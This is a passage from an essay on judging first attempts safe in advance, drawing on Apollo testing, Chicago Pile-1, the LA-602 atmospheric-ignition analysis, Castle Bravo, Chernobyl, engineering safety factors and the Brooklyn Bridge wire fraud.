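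Robotic missions helped prepare for the landing. The NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* discusses the Ranger, Surveyor and Lunar Orbiter programmes in connection with the choice of landing sites. Ranger probes took close-up pictures before crashing into the Moon. Surveyor landers had been setting down gently since 1966, so NASA knew the ground would hold a spacecraft.

### Design rules and ground tests

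Apollo's designers tried to ensure that no single failure would kill an astronaut or end the mission, and that the crew could still get home after a second failure in the same area. Kenneth Kleinknecht qualifies this aim in *Design Principles Stressing Simplicity* with the phrase "if it could be made so". The usual method was to design a simple component and install two of them. The main spacecraft had three fuel cells to make electricity, any one of which could have powered its return from the Moon.

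Some parts had no duplicate. The lunar module had a single engine for leaving the Moon, and if it had not fired, the astronauts would have died there. The designers removed ways for such engines to fail. The two propellants ignited on contact, so the engine needed no ignition system. Pressurized gas pushed the propellants into the chamber, so the engine needed no pumps. The chamber walls charred away slowly, so they needed no cooling system.

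The lunar module also had a second guidance system for aborting a landing, with completely different hardware and software. Kleinknecht says this removed the danger of a design fault common to both systems, although that wasn't the main reason for the choice. The earlier experiments on separately written programs suggest he was a little too confident, since different teams can make the same mistake.

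Another rule was to keep the connections between complicated machines few. Only about 100 wires joined the Saturn V to the spacecraft, and 36 joined the lunar module to the command and service module. Low explains that one person could fully understand the connection to the rocket and work out the effect of a change on either side. With ten times as many wires, he guessed, the job might have taken a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. NASA understood its machines partly because it had designed them to be easier to understand.

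Apollo's engineers tested their hardware extensively rather than trusting their reasoning alone. According to another chapter of the same volume, on NASA's test programme, hardware needs testing because designs are imperfect, materials don't behave as expected, and people make mistakes in manufacture and assembly, though in theory no tests should be needed once the concept is developed. The engineers dropped the capsule on land 48 times and into water 52 times, tested parachutes in 40 drops, and kept lunar modules for 2,652 hours in chambers that imitated the vacuum and temperatures of space.

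They also shook and heated individual components that were otherwise ready to install. About 5% failed the vibration tests and 10.3% failed the temperature tests. Low thought that if those failures had happened in flight, NASA would very likely still have been waiting for its first landing. Some of the failures came from design faults that earlier tests on a single specimen had missed. These figures are probably the best evidence that putting people on the Moon took more than good blueprints.

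NASA was reluctant to change a design it had already tested. Low assumed that any change, however simple, would void all previous test and flight experience. In the two years before the landing, a board he chaired considered 1,697 proposed changes and approved 1,341. It gave a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's pen the same technical scrutiny as a new hatch.

The engineers also had to explain every anomaly before the next flight, usually within about six weeks. On Apollo 10, a fuel-cell temperature that should have been steady began to swing up and down and set off an alarm. The swings did no harm, but until the engineers knew the cause, they could not be sure the swings would stay small on the next flight. They analysed the fuel cell's stability, measured its responses in the laboratory, and then ran a complete fuel cell to check the analysis. They found that a small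 disturbance could start the swings when the electrical load was high and the temperature low, and that the swings would never grow larger than those on Apollo 10. This is conceptual understanding as defined earlier, because it let the engineers predict how the fuel cell would behave on later flights.

Low took the number of anomalies on successful flights as evidence that the design was sound. The design certainly tolerated anomalies, but Apollo 10, the final rehearsal, had more of them than any flight before it. Two months before the landing, engineers were therefore still seeing the spacecraft behave in ways they had not expected.

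### What odds did NASA give?

NASA set numerical goals. According to *Perils of space*, a popular account, one manager wanted the risk of an astronaut's death to be one in a million, which the engineers in the room privately thought impossible. Robert Gilruth, who directed the Manned Spacecraft Center, suggested "three nines", or 999 chances in 1,000 of survival, and the others agreed.

Apollo could not have flown enough missions to show that it met this goal, which by the rule of three would have taken about 3,000 flights without a failure. Levine and McCarty write in *Apollo Experience Report* that even on the ground, NASA gave up on demonstrating hardware reliability statistically because it was impractical and too expensive. Instead, NASA put a limited amount of hardware through demanding tests and combined the results with analysis to reach what they call "engineering confidence".

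According to a much-repeated story, NASA calculated early on that its chance of success was less than 5%, and the administrator stopped the calculations because he feared such numbers would do irreparable harm. Harry Jones repeats this story in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, but for the figure he cites a 1989 article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and no study from the 1960s. He also repeats an estimate, from a book published in 2000, that 30 astronauts would die before three came home. That means ten lost crews for each successful one, or about a 9% chance of success, which doesn't quite match the first figure.

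So no primary source supports the number. There is better support for the general idea that someone produced a very pessimistic estimate. In their history of risk analysis at NASA, Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) write that failure probabilities for some Apollo missions came out far too high because analysts had used cautious estimates for every subsystem. The effect of this caution compounds quickly. If a mission needs 100 independent subsystems to work and an analyst gives each a 97% chance, the mission's chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. At 99.9% each, it is about 90%. The result therefore depends heavily on differences between subsystem estimates that are too small for any test to settle.

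NASA also probably did not stop predicting reliability altogether. *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control* (Levine, 1967) still listed prediction among the basic reliability tasks, and *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program* (White and Hock, 1967) described it as part of the programme. NASA may have dropped an overall reliability figure for the mission while its engineers kept calculating figures for the parts.

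Apollo's record doesn't settle who was right, except that 5% was far too low. NASA attempted seven landings and achieved six. A record that good would occur about once in ten million tries if each landing had a 5% chance of success, but once in 16 if each had a 50% chance. Nine crews went to the Moon and all nine came back, which rules out only a risk of death above about 28% per trip, so we can't tell from the results whether the goal of 999 in 1,000 was met or missed by a wide margin.

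Jones blames the neglect of numbers for what later happened with the Space Shuttle. Before *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles made 135 flights, and two ended in disaster. Jones's title makes the connection sound simpler than it was, since he also describes the political pressure to promise cheap and frequent launches. Still, confidence without numbers is hard to check, and people can carry it over from a successful programme to a later one where it isn't justified.

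### The computer alarms

The software that guided the lunar module was not formally proved correct. Methods for proving programs correct were only just appearing in print. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the software. In the section on testing and verification in the final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Software Effort*, verification means running the programs in simulations and checking the results.

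During Apollo 11's final descent, the computer displayed alarms with the codes 1202 and 1201, which meant that it had more jobs waiting than it could hold. Because of an electrical mismatch, a radar not needed for landing was sending the computer a stream of meaningless signals, and processing them used up time that other jobs needed. The programmers had prepared for overloads in general, so the computer restarted itself, dropped the less important jobs and carried on steering.

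Neither the crew nor mission control knew about the radar, but the controllers knew about the alarms because of a mistake they had made in a simulation shortly before the flight. The training staff had set off a similar alarm, and the controllers had called off a landing that could have gone ahead. Afterwards they wrote down which of the possible alarms required an abort. When the real alarm came, Jack Garman, a young engineer in a support room, recognized it as harmless as long as it didn't recur too often. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for guidance, told the flight director to continue.

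Besides the list, controllers had flight data to rely on. Low explains that they could see nearly every system on the lunar module with a delay of 6 to 10 seconds, and could compare measurements of its path from two onboard guidance systems and from ground tracking. The comparison showed that the computer was still guiding the craft correctly. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a former Apollo manager remembered the man calling "go" as about 25 years old and already a veteran.

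NASA's *Apollo Flight Mission Rules* (April 1969) set out responses to failures in advance so that staff could try them out in simulations before the launch. Some of the rules depended on careful reasoning about timing. If the radar for finding the other spacecraft failed before the two craft separated, they were to stay together, but if it failed afterwards, the mission could go on, because the crew had already taken the risk of meeting up without it. In a later review, NASA noted that working out such rules also trained people to respond to events that no rule covered.

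That ability mattered again on Apollo 12. Lightning hit the rocket 36.5 seconds after lift-off. It disconnected all three fuel cells at once, Kranz and Covington write in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*. The controller John Aaron recognized the odd pattern of readings from an earlier ground test and knew which switch would restore the data. Low thought that a less prepared team might have aborted both this launch and the Apollo 11 landing.

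### What went wrong on the way

The programme's worst failure happened on the ground. On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a countdown rehearsal and killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Engineers had filled the cabin with pure oxygen and put flammable material around possible ignition sources. The physics of fire in oxygen was already known, but according to Jones, the investigators found that nobody had identified the danger as severe.

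There had been broader warnings about the contractor's work. In December 1965 Samuel Phillips (1965), who directed the Apollo programme, had written to the president of North American Aviation that he was "definitely not satisfied" with its progress on the spacecraft and on a stage of the Saturn V. An engineer's retrospective for NASA also lists a test fire in 1966. After the deaths, NASA redesigned the cabin and fitted a hatch that an astronaut could open in less than ten seconds. Rice's *Apollo Experience Report* recounts that NASA also put its safety work under a single office and introduced formal hazard analysis.

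In April 1970, after two successful landings, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon. A ground procedure had put too high a voltage through the thermostat switches in the tank's heater and welded them shut. The tank then overheated, which damaged the insulation on some wires, and a short circuit in flight started a fire. The explosion also damaged the other oxygen tank. Having three fuel cells didn't help, because they all needed oxygen. The crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat, and Kleinknecht credits emergency procedures worked out beforehand and the ingenuity of the people involved.

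Duplication fails when a single event disables all the copies at once, as lightning did on Apollo 12 and an explosion did on Apollo 13.

### Why did it work?

The landing depended on several things, including known physics. Without it, the engineers could not have known which features of the Moon to imitate in rehearsals. They knew the Moon's gravity, so they could build a training craft with a jet engine that held up five-sixths of its weight. They knew how heat behaves in a vacuum, so they could rely on their test chambers, and the spacecraft flew to the Moon without a single thermal problem. This knowledge made the rehearsals valid, but it didn't reveal the bad components, the frost on the fuel line or the danger in the cabin.

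Rehearsal revealed most of those faults, and without it the mission would almost certainly have failed. Low called the depth and breadth of testing the most important factor in the spacecraft's reliability. He was the manager responsible and was writing about a success, which may have biased him, but the component failures support his claim.

Redundancy and human judgement dealt with problems that rehearsal had missed. Redundancy worked best against isolated faults, while people coped better with the unexpected, as when Armstrong took over the steering to avoid a boulder field. But people needed time and some working equipment. The controllers had both during the alarms, and the Apollo 13 crew had days and a second spacecraft. The Apollo 1 crew had only seconds and couldn't open the hatch. Human intervention also depended partly on rehearsal, since the controllers who intervened so well had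 practised for months.

Apollo 11 wasn't a first critical try in the strict sense used here. It was critical for Armstrong and Aldrin, who could not have tried again if the ascent engine had failed, but NASA could have. NASA had already continued after losing a crew, and it launched Apollo 12 only four months after Apollo 11. A disaster might have led Congress to end the programme, but the failure itself would not have prevented another attempt.

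The landing shows that people can succeed at an untried step when they have tried nearly all the steps around it. That fits Carlsmith's view that such successes come from practising where mistakes do less harm. It gives much less support to relying on understanding without such practice.

### Artemis II

NASA recently had to make a similar judgement about a part with no backup. In 2022, its Artemis I mission sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon. The capsule's heat shield is meant to char as it protects the capsule during re-entry, but this one unexpectedly lost chunks of charred material. According to a news report carried by the German site *Raumfahrt*, the shield was damaged in more than 100 places, some over an inch deep.

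Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the heat shield because it couldn't escape fast enough, and that the pressure had cracked the material. They had to decide whether to replace the shield for Artemis II, which would carry four people. They kept the design and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere, according to Particle.news' *NASA Says Artemis II Orion Heat Shield Performed as Expected After Splashdown*. No flight had tested that combination. The day before the capsule came back, Krishna (2026) reported in *Artemis II's last test* that NASA was confident but at least one prominent critic was still unconvinced.

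The Artemis II crew splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. In *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, the commander, Reid Wiseman, describes seeing a little char loss near the shield's edge. NASA's first inspection found far less damage than on Artemis I, consistent with ground tests done between the two flights. Paul Hill, a former director of mission operations at NASA, later counted about nine damaged places.

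Damage to the heat shield fell by roughly nine-tenths, as the engineers' explanation implied it should. This is better evidence for their explanation than the safe return, since the Artemis I capsule also came back intact. If they had been wrong about the gas, the new path might well have left the shield as badly scarred as before. They could form their explanation only because the earlier shield had failed in a small way, on a flight with nobody aboard, and had come back for them to examine.

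## How were the first reactor and the first nuclear explosion judged safe in advance?

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor could approach the dangerous point gradually and measure how close they were. Physicists had no such gradual test for whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, so they had to rely on calculation. Both groups turned out to be right, but others who knew a great deal of nuclear physics were badly wrong about the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954 and the Chernobyl reactor in 1986.

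### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942 under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. It was a heap of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium set in them. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. The graphite slows these down, which makes them more likely to split other nuclei. Some neutrons escape the pile instead, and impurities absorb others.

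The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. If k is below 1, a chain of fissions dies out. If k is exactly 1, the pile is critical and the reaction holds steady. If k is above 1, the reaction grows. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so builders can raise k by adding layers.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), nobody knew at first whether any arrangement of uranium and graphite could reach a k above 1. Fermi's group began measuring k in July 1941 with piles far too small to sustain a reaction. They put a neutron source at the bottom of a square column and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. If a is the width of the column and b is the height over which the number of neutrons falls by a factor of e (about 2.7), then

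k − 1 = L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where L measures how far a neutron typically travels. This k is the value for an endless pile with no surface. In one column a was 257 centimetres. Had each neutron exactly replaced itself, b would have been 57.8 centimetres, but the team measured 64.5. With L² at 666 square centimetres, k comes to 1.039. The physicists had therefore established that a large enough pile would work before they built one.

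*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team found out, during construction, how large the reactor had to be. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself. Below the critical size, each of these starts a short chain of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The total is ten neutrons when k is 0.9 and a hundred when k is 0.99. As k approaches 1, the count grows without limit, so its reciprocal falls to zero.

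Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the measured radioactivity, to allow for the effect of size alone.

| Layers | Foil count per minute | Radius squared divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
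| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the figures for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. A line through the figures for layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, and one through those for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53. These earlier forecasts would have been less accurate but safe, because anyone relying on them would have become careful too soon.

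The counts mattered because the theory was slightly off. Fermi later found that the small piles had led the team to underestimate k by 0.003 or 0.004. The error was in the dangerous direction, since the pile became critical at a smaller size than the measurements implied. The team had planned a sphere of about 75 layers, and *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official 1945 account, also records that the pile reached critical size before the sphere was complete. A rough calculation from Fermi's figures gives the finished sphere a k of about 1.01.

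The team could also stop the reaction in several ways. Well before layer 56, they slid strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile, and took them out once a day to check progress. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile below critical. Electromagnets also held two safety rods outside the pile against the pull of weights. If any of three separate detectors measured a neutron intensity above a set limit, or the current failed, the magnets let go and the weights pulled the rods in within about two seconds.

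### Delayed neutrons

The team stopped at layer 57. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was 0.06% larger than the last. How fast the reaction grew depended on how long a generation took.

More than 99% of the neutrons from fission come out at once. Fermi's data allow an estimate of how long these prompt neutrons lasted in the pile. At about 2,200 metres per second, a slow neutron would survive for about 11 milliseconds in pure graphite of the kind he used before a carbon nucleus absorbed it. In the pile, uranium took about 87% of the slow neutrons and graphite about 13%, so the lifetime was about 13% of 11 milliseconds, or 1.5 milliseconds. If all the neutrons had been prompt, the reaction would have grown by a factor of e every 0.0015/0.0006 = 2.5 seconds, doubling every 1.7 seconds. If nothing had stopped it, it would have been more than 20 billion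 times as strong after one minute.

But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235, the isotope that does most of the splitting, come out late. They come from fragments of the split nucleus that take about 13 seconds on average to release them. (Both are standard textbook values.) The average time between generations is then

0.9935 × 0.0015 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds

and the reaction grows by a factor of e in 0.086/0.0006, or about 143 seconds. A fuller calculation, which treats six groups of delayed neutrons separately, gives about 112 seconds. Fermi reported about two minutes, and also that the intensity doubled roughly once a minute, which works out at nearer 90 seconds. The constants therefore fit what he observed.

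Delayed neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, slowed the reaction's growth from a timescale of seconds to one of minutes. They can do this only while k stays below about 1.0065, when the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the chain reaction by themselves and it has to wait for the delayed ones. Chicago Pile-1 used about a tenth of the margin between 1 and 1.0065. With the cadmium removed, the 75-layer sphere would have had a k of 1.01, well above the limit, and its reaction would have grown by a factor of e in less than half a second.

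Near the critical point the pile responded even more slowly. When one control rod was a centimetre out of its balanced position, the intensity took about four hours to change by a factor of e. An operator could let the reaction grow, watch the recorder, and push the rod back in when the intensity reached the right level. On the first day the team let the power rise to about half a watt, when the automatic safety device ended the run.

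The Nuclear Museum notes that the scientists could not be sure they could control the reaction, and that the site was approved after Fermi gave assurances that an accident was very unlikely. When asked what he would do if something went wrong, he said he would walk away, "leisurely". He had good grounds for confidence. Physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, so he knew the reaction would start slowly, and he had a measurement of how close it was to starting. A bad accident could have harmed people in Chicago, but other physicists could have built another reactor, so the reactor was not a first critical try in the strict sense.

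### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If this fusion released enough energy to fuse the nitrogen in the surrounding air too, the reaction might spread around the world. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, was reportedly horrified. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

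This would have been a first critical try in the full sense. Physicists also could not test the danger in steps, as they had with the reactor by adding a layer and counting neutrons, because observing that air does not ignite at one temperature provides little evidence about whether it will at a higher one.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against ignition in Los Alamos report LA-602. They reasoned that a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses it.

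To calculate the gains, they had to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, which nobody had measured. They therefore assumed that every energetic enough collision in which the nuclei came close enough to touch produced a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a high figure for the reactions they thought likely, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released. Each assumption made ignition look easier than it probably was.

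The energy losses were better understood. In very hot air, electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of keeping the air hot.

The losses were greater than the gains at every temperature considered. The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose and fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 120 billion degrees.

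The lowest safety factor calculated was 1.6, which seems small when everyone on Earth is at risk, but it already includes pessimistic assumptions and applies at a temperature about a thousand times higher than a fission bomb reaches. A bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius for the hot region to retain enough of the energy from its own reactions. Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of bomb fuel releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it splits, so the bomb would need at least 1.2 million kilograms. The energy required is about 1,500 times that of Castle Bravo, the largest bomb the United States ever exploded.

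Another reason for confidence was that radiation in a larger fireball would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more of their energy, which would stop the reaction.

They still wrote that further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They allowed for a remote chance that the air could burn in a less simple way than the one they had analysed. They concluded that steam from a heated ocean would add hydrogen to the air but make it little more reactive. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

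The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place on 16 July 1945. Inside Science dates LA-602 to 1946, though popular accounts sometimes date it to six months before the test. The people who approved Trinity therefore can't have read it, and relied on earlier calculations. In a 1991 interview quoted by the forum user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown at Los Alamos that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible". Bethe's wording, nearly half a century later, is far more confident than the report's. LA-602 is therefore a good example of how to argue about a danger that can't be tested, but weaker evidence of how well anyone had argued before Trinity.

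As with the Large Hadron Collider, the harmless outcome is little evidence of how good the reasoning was, so we have to judge the argument by its steps. It holds up well because it has several layers: bombs can't reach the required temperature, energy losses would exceed energy production even if they did, and a larger fireball would lose energy even faster. But the layers aren't fully independent, because they share much of the same physics.

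### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, its designers expected five to six megatons and got 15. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in their official history of the test, *Castle Bravo*, that fallout reached several inhabited islands within hours and exposed about 665 residents to too much radiation. Both the wind and the size of the explosion contributed to this.

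Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2013). The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers had counted on the lithium-6, which splits into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, fuses very readily with deuterium.

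The designers had expected almost nothing from the other 60% of the lithium, which was lithium-7. But The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium too. This reaction requires fast neutrons, which a hydrogen bomb produces in abundance. The designers had therefore left most of the lithium fuel out of their prediction.

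LA-602 had handled a similar gap in knowledge by assuming the worst case. Bravo's designers in effect assumed that the lithium they didn't count as fuel would add nothing to the yield. Counting all the lithium would have given them 2.5 times as much fuel, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was 2.5 times the six they predicted. The exact match is partly luck, since a bomb's yield doesn't simply rise in proportion to its fuel. Even so, this crude upper limit would have shown them that they needed a much larger danger zone.

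Earlier tests could not have exposed the mistake. The first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, used liquid deuterium fuel, which contains no lithium-7. Physicists could have measured the reaction in a laboratory if they had thought it worth measuring. Bravo exposed the mistake, so the designers could allow for lithium-7 in later bombs.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether its turbine, while slowing down, could power the cooling pumps. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The most careful official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, in which an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its 1986 findings. It includes a report by a Soviet commission that examined the design documents.

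Those documents gave a theory of why the reactor was safe. The main danger was a loss of water. Water absorbs some neutrons, so if it boils away, k can rise. The designers calculated that after a major pipe break, k would first rise by about twice the delayed-neutron fraction, the 0.65% that made Fermi's pile controllable, and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. Later calculations, the earliest from 1980, showed that in a reactor with partly used fuel, k would rise by about five times that fraction and stay there. After an increase that large, the reaction would grow too fast for delayed neutrons to slow it.

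From 1973 onwards, operators at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, found that the effect of steam on reactivity changed from slightly negative with fresh fuel to strongly positive as the fuel aged. The Soviet commission complained that nobody had properly analysed the gap between these measurements and the design values.

The shutdown rods had a separate flaw. Each had a graphite section hanging beneath its absorbing section, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in completely, compared with two seconds at Chicago.

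Whether this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly inserted. The commission cites later research which found that a shutdown signal strongly reduced k when the equivalent of about 30 rods was left in the reactor, but raised k for the first eight seconds when the equivalent of only seven was left.

Engineers had discovered the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The scientific institute responsible for the design warned that an emergency shutdown could increase the reaction at low power, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed better rods and, until these were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The chief designer told the other power stations to expect restrictions, but none came, and in the IAEA group's words, "apparently the matter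 was forgotten". Many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but almost exactly those conditions were present on the night of the accident.

An earlier warning had been handled in a similar way. After an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, a government commission recommended work on a faster shutdown system. Officials publicly blamed a manufacturing defect, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had happened.

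The operators had planned to run their test at 700 megawatts or more but could not get the power back up after it dropped, so they went ahead at 200. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor going. The rules required at least 15 equivalent rods to remain, but the control room had no convenient display of the number, and a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. The operators thought the rule was there to help them keep the power even across the reactor, and did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown dangerous.

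The IAEA group doesn't claim to know what began the final surge. Falling water flow probably contributed, and the group thinks inserting the rods was probably decisive. In 1986 it had largely accepted the Soviet account, which blamed the operators. In 1992 it put more weight on the design, though it still thought the operators had been wrong to improvise changes to the test. Within a month and a half of the accident, Soviet authorities announced changes, including more absorbers in the reactor and a limit on how far operators could withdraw the rods. Engineers later added a shutdown system that works in under 2.5 seconds.

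### What separated the successes from the failures?

The failures happened even though the designers knew the basic physics. Bravo's designers understood fusion well enough to build the bomb, and Soviet engineers had found both of the RBMK's main faults before 1986. Fermi's theory had an error too, but his team checked it against a new measurement every night, at a stage when a wrong prediction could not yet hurt anyone, and used the measurements to decide when to stop. The RBMK's designers had measurements that contradicted their documents but kept relying on the documents.

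It also mattered who had the knowledge. Fermi worked out the theory, planned the measurements and was in the room when the pile started. The Soviet Union divided these jobs among designers, a scientific institute, power stations and a weak regulator. One group's knowledge of the rods could protect Reactor 4 only if it reached the people running the reactor, or if someone had the authority to make the change without them. An organization can therefore be unsafe even when its files correctly explain the danger.

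Where measurement was impossible, confidence depended on how unknowns were handled. Nobody could measure how nitrogen behaved at a hundred billion degrees, but LA-602 set an upper limit on what it could plausibly do. Conservation of energy and the size of a nucleus helped to supply that limit. Without a trustworthy limit, people can't calculate a worst case, however cautious they are.

Fermi's team was also lucky that uranium releases some of its neutrons after a delay. If it released them all at once, the nightly counts would still have pointed to layer 56, but the finished pile would have doubled its power every 1.7 seconds, too fast to control comfortably by hand. Whether AI will allow such a gradual and measurable approach is a separate question.

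## How often do well-understood designs fail at first use, and what do margins save?

Engineers make bridges considerably stronger than their calculations require, and most new bridges stand. The extra strength protects a bridge when familiar things turn out worse than expected, such as a heavier load or weaker steel, but it may not protect against an effect the designers left out. Rockets and Moon landers can have much less extra strength because it adds weight, and most organizations fail the first time they try to build one.

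### How a factor of safety works

A rod that breaks at 200 tonnes and has to carry 100 has a factor of safety of 2. But loads vary from day to day, and rods from the same mill differ in strength, so an unusually heavy load may one day fall on an unusually weak rod. The load–strength model treats both load and strength as random. *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, a set of lecture notes from Auburn University, defines a part's reliability as the probability that its strength is greater than the load on it.

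Suppose the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the strength averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20. (The standard deviation measures spread; in a normal distribution, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The gap, strength minus load, then averages 100. If load and strength vary independently, its standard deviation is √(15² + 20²) = 25. The rod breaks when the gap falls below zero, which is four standard deviations below its average. In a normal distribution this happens about 3 times in 100,000.

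The table shows what happens when the figures change.

| Average load and strength | Factor of safety | Standard deviations of load and strength | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 150 | 1.5 | 15 and 20 | 1 in 44 |
| 100 and 200 | 2 | 15 and 20 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 100 and 250 | 2.5 | 15 and 20 | 1 in a billion |
| 100 and 200 | 2 | 30 and 40 | 1 in 44 |

Two rows have the same safety factor of 2, but the chance of failure is about 700 times higher in one than in the other. A safety factor is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless we also know how much the load and the strength vary. The smallest probabilities also depend on the far ends of the distributions, where nobody has data. If one rod in a thousand comes from a bad batch with half the normal strength, about half of those rods will break. That adds about 50 failures in 100,000 to the original 3.

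Thoft-Christensen, in *Recent Advances in Structural Systems Reliability Theory*, analyzes a frame made of a beam on two columns, with seven points where the metal might give way. The chance that at least one point gives way is about 5%, but the others can take over its load, so the chance that enough points give way for the frame to collapse is only about 1 in 70,000.

Such calculations cover only the failure modes that engineers recognize, such as buckling or metal fatigue. Thoft-Christensen adds that most structures fail for unexpected reasons, usually a major mistake in planning, design, construction or use. A textbook chapter, *System Reliability*, warns that the calculated probabilities are much smaller than the failure rates seen in practice. Ord and colleagues' point about arguments that may be wrong applies to the steel rod. If the rod also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in some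 way that the model omits, raising the factor of safety from 2 to 2.5 lowers the total risk only from about 103 in 100,000 to about 100 in 100,000.

This is one reason engineers keep using margins. The encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* lists two purposes for them: to cover variation, such as in the strength of steel, and to cover gaps in knowledge, including faults in the models. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, consider them indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. That is reasonable, but a margin helps against an unforeseen problem only if the problem increases the load or reduces the strength that the margin covers.

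### The Brooklyn Bridge

Washington Roebling took charge of the Brooklyn Bridge in 1869, after the death of his father John, who had designed it. It was to be the longest suspension bridge in the world and the first to hang from steel wire. Roebling gave the main cables a factor of safety of six and explained why in the *Report of the Chief Engineer of the New York & Brooklyn Bridge* (1877). The wire might rust or have manufacturing defects, and the bridge would probably end up heavier than planned, which he said nearly always happens. He also did not want to load the wire so heavily that it stretched permanently.

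He accepted a margin of between two and three for the anchorages, the blocks of masonry that hold down the ends of the cables, because they involved only "granite and gravity". He had no good data on how the iron saddles on top of the towers would shift during construction, so he set them a foot back towards the land, where he expected them to be safe whichever way they moved.

The Brooklyn Bridge's trustees bought the cable wire from J. Lloyd Haigh, although Roebling had advised them to investigate him first. The Daily Beast's *Corruption Was Built Into the Brooklyn Bridge* reports that one trustee, Abram Hewitt, held the mortgage on Haigh's mill. Roebling told his inspectors to test every coil. Haigh tried to bribe them, and when that failed, he swapped the wire after they had passed it. A wagon would leave the mill with good wire and a certificate, stop at another building to exchange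 the load for rejected wire, and continue to the bridge. The good wire then went back to the mill for the inspectors to pass again. The inspectors caught on in July 1878, after noticing that the pile of rejected wire never grew.

By then the cables contained as much as 221 tons of bad wire, which nobody could take out. Roebling put the remaining factor of safety at five, according to Griggs (2016) in *Brooklyn Bridge, Part 2*. This seems to have been a cautious estimate. The bridge needed about 3,400 tons of wire, so even if the bad wire had carried no load, the factor would have been about 5.6, assuming the bad wire was evenly spread.

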